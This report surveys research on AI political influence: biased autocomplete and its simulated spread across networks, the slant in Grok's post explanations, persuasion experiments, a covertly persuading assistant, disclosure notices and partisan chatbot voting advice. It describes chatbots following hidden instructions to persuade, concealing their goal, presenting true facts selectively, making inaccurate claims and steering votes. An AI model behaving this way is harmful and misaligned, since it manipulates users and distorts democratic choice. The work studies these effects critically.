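Suppose the residents of a town start with an average opinion of 0.40 about the homes, which is slightly against them. Stubbornness is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. The AI changes the average message from 0.40 to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44, a shift of 0.04 that few readers would notice. After one round, the average opinion is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.432. Residents write their next messages from that position, and the AI edits those too.

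| Round | Average opinion | Average message after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.490 |
| 7 | 0.503 | 0.533 |
| Long run | 0.514 | 0.543 |

By the seventh round, the town leans slightly in favour. Without the AI, the average would have stayed at 0.40. If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, a formula gives the final result directly:

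long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × first change

With these numbers, the long-run shift is 0.8 / 0.28 × 0.04 = 0.114, nearly three times the first change. Whether a bias grows depends on how far people let their neighbours move them. If stubbornness were 0.6, the long-run shift would be only 0.025, smaller than the first change, and the town would still lean against the homes.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real social networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, in which the AI's edits followed the pattern they had measured in Gemma. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the first change. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

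The study used real AI edits but simulated the spread of opinion, and no person in it read an edited post. The researchers chose the levels of stubbornness, assumed that users of the AI accept every edit, and left out newspapers, events and all other influences on opinion. Experiments with people support parts of the process it models. People rarely edit what AI writes for them, and Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a scale of 0 to 100 than the same writers' own paragraphs did. But nobody has shown that these effects build up over repeated rounds in a real network. The model could also underestimate the influence of AI, because editing a message in the model never changes the sender's opinion, while the autocomplete experiments suggest that it can.

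### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

AI can also affect how people understand a message after someone has posted it. X's "Explain this post" button uses Grok, xAI's chatbot, to give three short points of background. X has published the instructions Grok receives, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature outside the platform.

The study used 78 posts about abortion, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, which produced 1,170 points of background. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, classified each point as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

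On pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's points supported the post's position, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. On pro-life posts, most of the points supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. Grok supported pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

The audit measured which side each point helped, not whether it was accurate, so these points may have been true. The examples used to teach GPT-5.4 how to judge included statistics, such as the risk of dying from an abortion compared with the risk of dying in childbirth, which counted as supporting abortion.

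To find the cause, the researchers removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. The bias fell significantly only when they removed the instruction to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". Including this instruction widened the gap by an estimated 20 points, and without it the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The posts were the same each time, so differences between the pro-life and pro-choice posts cannot explain this effect.

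Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues' own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (2026), attributes the imbalance to the words about mainstream narratives. However, the experiment removed the whole sentence, so it did not isolate the effect of those words. The word "based" may also have contributed, because it is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects and is popular on the political right. Testing each phrase separately would show which words caused the imbalance.

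The audit also covered only one topic, using posts from 2016, and nobody tested whether reading Grok's explanations changes people's minds. The audit shows that a company can bias a feature with one sentence, but not how much that bias has affected opinion on X.

### Influence that stays hidden after disclosure

Autocomplete in its usual form fails the process test because users could not see that it favoured one side. The test is harder to apply to the participants who were warned, because they knew about the bias and their attitudes shifted anyway. Some of that shift may have been ordinary persuasion, since the suggestions contained real arguments and also had an effect when read as a list. The additional effect of showing them mid-sentence is harder to defend as reasoning. If the process test required only that the operator disclose the influence, a system could pass even if people who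 knew about the influence could not resist it.

Asking people, even experts, whether a conclusion is their own does not help much either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several judgement calls, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A planning officer who drafts a report with AI might be equally confident that the judgement was hers.

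Grok's explanations raise a different problem, because the instruction behind the bias was public. Someone who presses the button sees three points of background but none of Grok's instructions. Even a user who looked them up would have had trouble predicting the bias, because the relevant instruction does not mention abortion and tells Grok to remain objective. There is also no evidence that X intended to help one side, so Klenk's description of manipulation as careless fits this case better than definitions that require someone to target a weakness.

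Published instructions also help only if they are the ones in use. In 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic material, xAI blamed a line in Grok's instructions about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out that this line had never appeared in the published versions, and suggested that xAI publish every change automatically. Earlier that year, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI essentially confirmed that someone had changed Grok's instructions.

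Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law covers this kind of influence. The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence votes, but an explanation button has no such stated purpose. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to address risks to public debate, but it is unclear whether a court would count slightly biased edits as such a risk. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes this as a gap in the law.

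A council that added a similar button to its consultation page could test it without waiting for a court. Staff could have the system explain 40 comments for the homes and 40 against, then count how often the background it gives supports each side. If the counts differed, they could remove the instructions one sentence at a time until they found the cause. They would need to repeat the test whenever anyone changed the instructions or the supplier replaced the model.

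## Chatbots that persuade with facts

The background Grok gave on posts about abortion may have been accurate and still helped one side. In experiments on political persuasion, supplying facts is often the most effective way for a chatbot to change people's minds. This is a problem for anyone who wants to let chatbots inform people but not influence them, because the same sentences can do both.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

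*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, from three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one of 707 positions on British politics. They compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

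Many people had expected larger models, and models that know something about the user, to be the most persuasive. Both helped, but other changes helped more:

| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Knowing the user's views or background | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (openly available models) | 2.3 |
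| An instruction to persuade with facts and evidence | 2.3 |

The last row comes from a comparison of eight randomly assigned instructions. Models told to rely on facts moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, was less persuasive than that basic instruction.

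Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When instructed to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. At those rates, a listener would hear about 16 accurate and nine inaccurate claims out of 25, compared with about eight accurate and two inaccurate claims out of ten.

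The inaccuracies were probably a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that checked its facts might therefore persuade people just as well.

### Faster than a debating champion

If the number of claims matters, AI has an advantage because it can type faster than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for a £1,000 prize.

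| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also gave people more time to think of objections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. But people's ratings of the AI fell most on how much they had learned from it and how strong its arguments were, which is consistent with information being what persuaded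 them.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little idea which claims were accurate, since the share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt that the partner had lied or made things up. A resident who cannot spot a false claim about rents is unlikely to notice that a true claim about green space is missing.

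Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

Changing someone's opinion also does not necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that facts about an issue were among the most effective ways to change attitudes but, in one experiment, the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. Facts about what an action achieves may work better. In the contest with professional canvassers, AI described what donations to Save the Children accomplish, and people gave an average of 21 pence more from a £1 bonus than after a non-political chat. The canvassers increased donations by 7 pence. A council that hears from residents only through comments and petitions might therefore miss a change in opinion,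 or receive a surge of comments from people whose opinions had hardly changed.

### When facts are not the best strategy

The advantage of facts depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same fact-based instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were a higher US minimum wage and lower university fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, chatbots from late 2025 argued against each person's existing view. The figures below are the resulting changes in the percentage of people on the chatbot's side:

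| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. The drop for GPT-5 is more credible because an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also became less persuasive when told to use facts.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Shifts were no larger in conversations that made more use of named sources and numbers, but they were larger when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call a representative. This link may partly run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative to someone who already seems persuaded. GPT-5 often urged people to act when left to choose its own approach.

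These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable claims, while Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the sources and numbers were. "The council has not built a home for six years" is a checkable claim without a source. Still, the best strategy for one model may be a poor one for another. Models without the fact-based instruction also appealed more to fairness, rights and other moral principles. A rule against moral appeals might have made GPT-5 less persuasive, but it would not have had that effect on Claude.

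### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these participants were in a study that gave them a political topic to discuss. To study ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own AI assistant for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to do things like plan trips and check political claims.

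The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight more weeks. One group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It was to do so briefly and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

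Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The 0.034 effect only just passed the researchers' test for statistical significance. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would change the vote by about 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation would change it by about 21 points.

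Many people in the hidden-argument group never saw the argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of their conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention.

Limited exposure explains part of the gap. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If it affected only the people who heard the argument because of it, the effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

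The rest of the difference probably comes from length and timing. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation in the hidden-argument group and 212 in the open group. People in the open group also answered the questions right after the conversation, while those in the hidden group might have seen the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the hidden instruction had an effect of 0.099. Because the experiment compared a few passing remarks with a focused debate, we can't conclude that hiding an argument makes it weaker.

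Laboratory experiments measure how much a persuasive conversation changes the opinions of people who have one. If 5% of a town has a conversation that moves each person by 12 points, the town's average opinion moves by only 0.6 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since few people discuss any one political topic with a chatbot.

This is reassuring about a general-purpose assistant but much less so about the council's system, because everyone who opens it has come to talk about the park. In an earlier test on the same platform, which is a closer comparison, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of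 remarks about basic income. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101.

Participants exposed to the hidden argument were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues think that losing customers would discourage a company from hiding arguments this way. A council has less reason to worry, because residents who dislike its chatbot cannot switch to another council's.

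### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested that approach in the week before the rule took effect. Each of 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy positions, chosen because AI had changed many people's minds about them in the 2025 experiments. The chatbot always used the fact-based instruction, and only the on-screen notice varied.

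| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content is AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label made no meaningful difference, although nearly everyone remembered seeing it. It gave them no new information, since at least 98% of people without a label also knew they had talked to an AI.

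The longer notice said "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position the chatbot would argue for. It also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to keep its goal secret. People who saw this notice argued more with the chatbot in their heads and found it more manipulative. They also disapproved more of the campaign supposedly behind it. The experiment tested the notice as a whole, so it cannot show which part caused these reactions. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal could have been enough by itself.

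A more general warning may be enough. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 US participants that chatbots "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments, one of them about building denser housing in participants' own neighbourhoods, the warning cut the chatbot's influence by about half. Saying which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference, and people's overall trust in AI did not fall significantly.

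About half of the shift remained in both experiments. Each participant also had only one conversation, and people may stop reading a notice they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a notice about purpose is reliable only if its writer is honest, and argue that the law should make such notices binding and open to audit.

### Why the warning works in chat and not in autocomplete

Warnings about biased autocomplete did not reduce its influence, probably in part because of how the arguments reach people. People who know a chatbot's purpose can look for flaws in its argument, which clearly isn't their own, but an autocomplete suggestion becomes part of what they are writing, so resisting it means arguing against their own words. Bhat and colleagues found that when writers adapt a suggestion, they put the AI's framing into their own tone, experiences and reasoning.

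The wording of the warnings may also matter. According to Scientific American, the autocomplete researchers warned people about misinformation. Someone who expects false statements may check whether a suggestion is true, and a suggestion that mentions the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment would pass that check. Orchinik and Rand warned people that a chatbot might present information selectively, which is the right thing to look for when most claims are true. But the autocomplete warnings also said the AI was biased, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

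Timing is an even weaker explanation, because Orchinik and Rand warned participants before the conversation, as the autocomplete researchers did with some of theirs. A direct test would give everyone the same arguments and the same warning, and randomly assign them to a chatbot or autocomplete. If the warning helped only in the chat, the act of writing would be the likely reason it failed with autocomplete.

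### Changed beliefs or changed weights

Nearly all these studies measure attitudes to policies. In terms of the weighted score for the park, a shift of 12 points could come from new beliefs about what a policy would do, from new value weights, or from considerations that the chatbot never mentioned. Facts persuaded people more than moral reframing did, which suggests that much of the shift came from new beliefs. But moral reframing appeals to values that people already hold, so its weaker results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot can change those values.

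Two of the questionnaires come close to separating beliefs from values. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked whether a policy "would have good consequences", and average agreement rose from 50.5 to 59.5. That rise may reflect a change in belief, but it could also reflect a change in values, because a resident who starts to care more about affordability will think the consequences of building are better even if she expects the same number of homes and the same rents. Velez and colleagues asked whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which is closer to a value, but in their main results they average the answers with those to two questions about basic income itself.

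Rahman and colleagues and Teng and colleagues measured value priorities and moral judgements more directly, but neither study tested a chatbot with instructions to persuade through facts. Combining the two approaches would take only a few more questions. Before and after the conversation, researchers could ask the resident:

- How much would each option do for affordability and for green space?
- How would she divide 100 points of importance between them?
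- What else matters to her in this decision?

Suppose the chatbot gives her a series of facts about housing, and her answers change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of building on affordability | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weight on affordability | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Weight on green space | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Building's score minus the park's score | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Her preference has moved by 0.15 towards building. The change in her belief alone would have moved it by 0.05, and the change in her weights alone would have moved it by 0.09. The remaining 0.01 comes from the two changes acting together. In this example, most of the movement comes from the weights, although the chatbot made no claim about what she should value.

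People may not report their beliefs and weights accurately, and someone who has changed her mind may adjust her other answers to match. Researchers can check this by asking her about the disused depot, where she used to prefer a garden but, with her new weights, should prefer flats by 0.30 to 0.24. They would also have to ask what she expects the flats to achieve, because a fact such as "new homes bring down rents across the town" changes her beliefs about both sites.

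Researchers could also correct any false claims and ask all the questions again a month later. If her weights stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 after she learned that the claims behind them were wrong, the conversation would have changed something besides her information.

### Who chooses the facts

If all of the claims are true, a defender of such chatbots can say that this is how deliberation should work. People learn relevant facts and change their minds without being flattered or threatened. Hackenburg and colleagues, writing about AI and human experts, accept that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, as long as its claims are accurate and people can absorb them. They add that the fair comparison is with the political messages people would otherwise have received, many of which are also selective or misleading.

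This defence works best for facts that represent the evidence fairly. Suppose 40 true facts bear on the park, 20 on each side, and the council's system gives the resident 12, all in favour of the homes. If she assumes it chose them impartially, she will conclude that the case for building is overwhelming, since 12 random picks would all favour the homes less than once in 40,000 tries. If she knows it was told to argue for the homes, she can conclude only that at least 12 such facts exist, because it would have given her those 12 however strong the case against was.

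People therefore have good reason to discount true statements when they learn what a chatbot is for. But a discount of about half could be too small, leaving them swayed by whoever wrote the instructions, or so large that they ignore good evidence. To find out, researchers would need a third group that heard both sides at equal length. If people who knew the chatbot's purpose ended up with opinions similar to that group's, the notice would have led them to discount by about the right amount.

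Fact-checking alone would not catch this kind of selection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which persuaders tried to lead people to a wrong answer. AI persuaders made technically true but misleading statements in 37% of conversations, and in one analysis such statements were associated with greater success. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic. But persuaders almost never used these statements without also making false ones, so a fact-checker could still have found false claims in most of those conversations. There might be none to find if a system's developers had removed the false claims but not the misleading selection of true ones.

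Someone has to select the facts even when nobody intends to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that the companies behind the best models could give one side an advantage in political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That risk would remain even if both sides had equal access to the same model.

The council could show its system's instructions above the chat and present the other side's case at the same length. It could also ask supporters and opponents of the homes to agree on a list of facts, and have the system draw equally from both sides. The two groups would probably disagree about whether the list should include the bats in the old trees.

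## Chatbots asked how to vote, and the rules on political neutrality

A chatbot that helps someone choose a party has to pick the issues, identify every party's position on them, and set how much each issue counts. Younger people are the most willing to ask for this help. In a Dutch survey from the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older.

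### The Dutch test of four chatbots

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. It gave the chatbots profiles of typical voters for each party in parliament and asked which party each voter should choose. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 profiles per party, which would make 3,000 for the 15 parties then in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports a total of 1,500 and says the chatbots had to name the three best matches.

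According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' (AP) *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. If the AP spread its profiles evenly over 15 parties, accurate advice would have put those two first about 13% of the time. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the Farmer-Citizen Movement (BBB), almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

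Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thinks chatbots pick a party that seems safe for the voter's side of the political spectrum, and have trouble distinguishing parties that agree on most issues. His explanation fits the two parties the chatbots recommended most, which were on course to win the most seats, according to polls. It fits less well with JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, which the chatbots recommended surprisingly often.

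The AP called on companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. In written answers to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the interior minister said that the AP's report had helped prompt talks with the companies about their responsibilities. By then, municipal elections were approaching and new AI voting aids had appeared. A member of parliament complained that these aids contained many errors and even included parties that did not exist. One aid, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it offline. The minister said that no Dutch authority had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids.

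### One voter and two advisers

Conventional voting aids ask users about a fixed list of policy statements, often about 30, and compare their answers with the parties' positions. Many also let users mark the issues that matter most to them. The AP argues that Kieskompas and StemWijzer do not give voting advice, because they only show which parties fit the user's preferences.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a standard formula for this kind of matching:

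match = −(sum, over all issues, of importance × distance between voter and party)

Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. A match of 0 means perfect agreement, and lower numbers mean a worse fit. Suppose the resident from the park example is voting in a town election with three parties:

| Issue | Her position | Importance to her | Homes Party | Parks Party | Civic Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
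| Build more homes | 8 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Protect the parks | 8 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Raise local taxes | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

The Civic Party's match is −(4 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 2) = −24. The Parks Party gets −28 and the Homes Party −30, so the voting aid puts the Civic Party first. She can check every number, and she chose the importance ratings herself.

Now she instead tells a chatbot that the town needs more homes, that she would hate to lose the parks, and that taxes are about right. The chatbot has to weight these issues somehow. If it behaves as if homes had an importance of 5 and parks only 2, the Homes Party scores −22 and the Civic Party −23, so the chatbot recommends the Homes Party. It fails the source test because it has replaced her weights with its own, even though it has not changed her values.

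A factual mistake could also change the advice. Suppose the chatbot uses her weights correctly but relies on an old article that puts the Civic Party at 4 on parks instead of 6. The Civic Party's match falls to −32, and the chatbot recommends the Parks Party. In both cases she sees a party's name and a fluent explanation, and she can't tell from these whether the chatbot misjudged her priorities or the party's policy.

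An auditor could look for hidden weights by changing one rating at a time. Under the formula, the Homes Party overtakes the Civic Party only when the importance of parks drops below 2. If the chatbot already favors the Homes Party at 3, it is either giving parks less weight than the voter asked for or placing the parties differently. Asking it separately where each party stands would help show which.

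### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza made this comparison using a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Respondents said where they stood on taxes and public services, immigration, and climate change, and how important each issue was to them. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash which party each person should have voted for. They then applied the formula to the same answers, using experts' estimates of where the parties stood.

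Gemini's advice agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. For just over half, its advice matched their views on these issues better than the party they had chosen did, and for about 12% the match was worse. The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Conventional voting aids mainly attract young, educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot could help voters those aids seldom reach.

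But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample. The formula recommended it to about 20%, and 15% said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, while the formula recommended it to 5%. When Gemini and the formula disagreed, they mostly chose parties on the same side of politics. Nearly all the extra AfD recommendations went to people for whom the formula recommended the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

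The comparison assumes that the experts placed the parties correctly. The formula's choice is the best match by definition, so Gemini could equal it but never beat it, even if Gemini's advice reflected a more recent change in a party's policy. Gemini also received the voters' answers as numbers, in batches of 20 people, which is unlike an ordinary conversation. According to the paper, Gemini received only preferences and priorities, but the paper also lists each person's actual vote among the data columns that the researchers kept. If Gemini received those votes, they may have affected its advice.

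Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini treats the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. These explanations would call for different fixes, and the advice alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

Danish researchers asked chatbots to recommend parties to imaginary voters based on the answers of real candidates. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some models never put the Conservatives or Venstre first (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). The chatbots' own answers to political questions placed them in the centre or to the left of it. Liberal Alliance is on the right, so a chatbot's own answers do not reliably predict which parties it will favour.

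### Wrong dates and partisan advice

Tests from 2026 often combine problems with factual answers and problems with voting advice, which need different remedies. An election office can supply the correct registration deadline, but the choice of party depends on what the voter values. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" in 90% of answers about elections. Nearly 36% of answers contained a factual error, so the 90% figure is a poor measure of how often the chatbots misinformed people.

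Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics from seven AI tools were wrong or out of date in October, before the US midterms. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the web.

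ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, but 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) checked over 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

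A wrong date can keep someone from voting, but it makes no claim about values, so the content test would not catch it. Such failures can also affect some groups more than others. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Most AI assistants avoid naming a party, but they differ widely. For the Spanish election of 29 November 2026, researchers put 61 questions to six AI assistants in four languages, for a total of 1,464 answers. According to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), 10.2% of the answers recommended a party directly:

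| Assistant | Direct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Grok | 40.6% |
| ChatGPT | 14.3% |
| Google's AI search tools | under 3% |
| Gemini and Claude | under 1% |

ChatGPT's rate had fallen from over 43% since January, while Grok's had risen by five percentage points. In another 20% of its answers, ChatGPT suggested several parties based on the user's priorities.

The Spanish questions, such as "which party handles immigration best?", did not include the user's preferences. A chatbot that names one party has to apply some standard for good handling of immigration, and that standard cannot have come from the user. In the Dutch and German tests, the prompts included the voters' preferences, and the chatbots only had to apply them. A recommendation in answer to the Spanish questions therefore fails the source test more clearly, even if the party is a sensible choice.

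Chatbots' reluctance to say how to vote depends partly on how hard the user pushes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude at first declined when a Los Angeles voter photographed her ballot and asked whom to vote for. In an NPR test, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates when pressed.

An answer can also lean towards one side without recommending anyone. Researchers at Princeton asked 160 ChatGPT users in five US states to put the same questions to their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The difference seemed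 to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly changed.

That shift is small, the results are preliminary, and two AI models did the rating. Users are also least likely to notice this kind of slant, because it matches their own views. The user did not bring up her values in this conversation, and she may have wanted an answer that would test her loyalties, although ChatGPT was arguably only applying values she had already expressed. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, MIT researchers studying the same subject told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

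### European law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI that rely on subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

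This ban combines the process test with a demanding version of the effect test. Suppose a party secretly pays for a chatbot that invents scandals about the party's rivals. The technique would probably meet the process test, but a regulator would still have to show that it changed people's decisions and that the harm was significant. To check, the regulator would need the chatbot's instructions and an experiment comparing its users with similar people who used an honest version. Gemini's preference for the AfD would probably fall outside the ban, since nobody has shown that it comes from a manipulative technique.

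The Act lists systems meant to influence votes as high-risk rather than banning them, so their providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien wrote that the new rules would start in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone these duties to December 2027.

None of the four tests matches this entry exactly, because the entry depends on the system's purpose, which the provider largely defines in its own instructions and marketing. A website marketed as an AI voting aid is therefore much easier to classify than a general chatbot whose provider says it is not for voting advice, no matter how often the chatbot gives such advice. The AP argues that any AI system that provides voting advice should meet the high-risk requirements. If providers had to keep the records those requirements call for, auditors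 could see the instructions and test results that the content and process tests require.

### The American order on federal AI

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order mainly applies the content test, but its exception for visible judgements is based partly on the process test.

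In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to collect documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Suppliers must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles.

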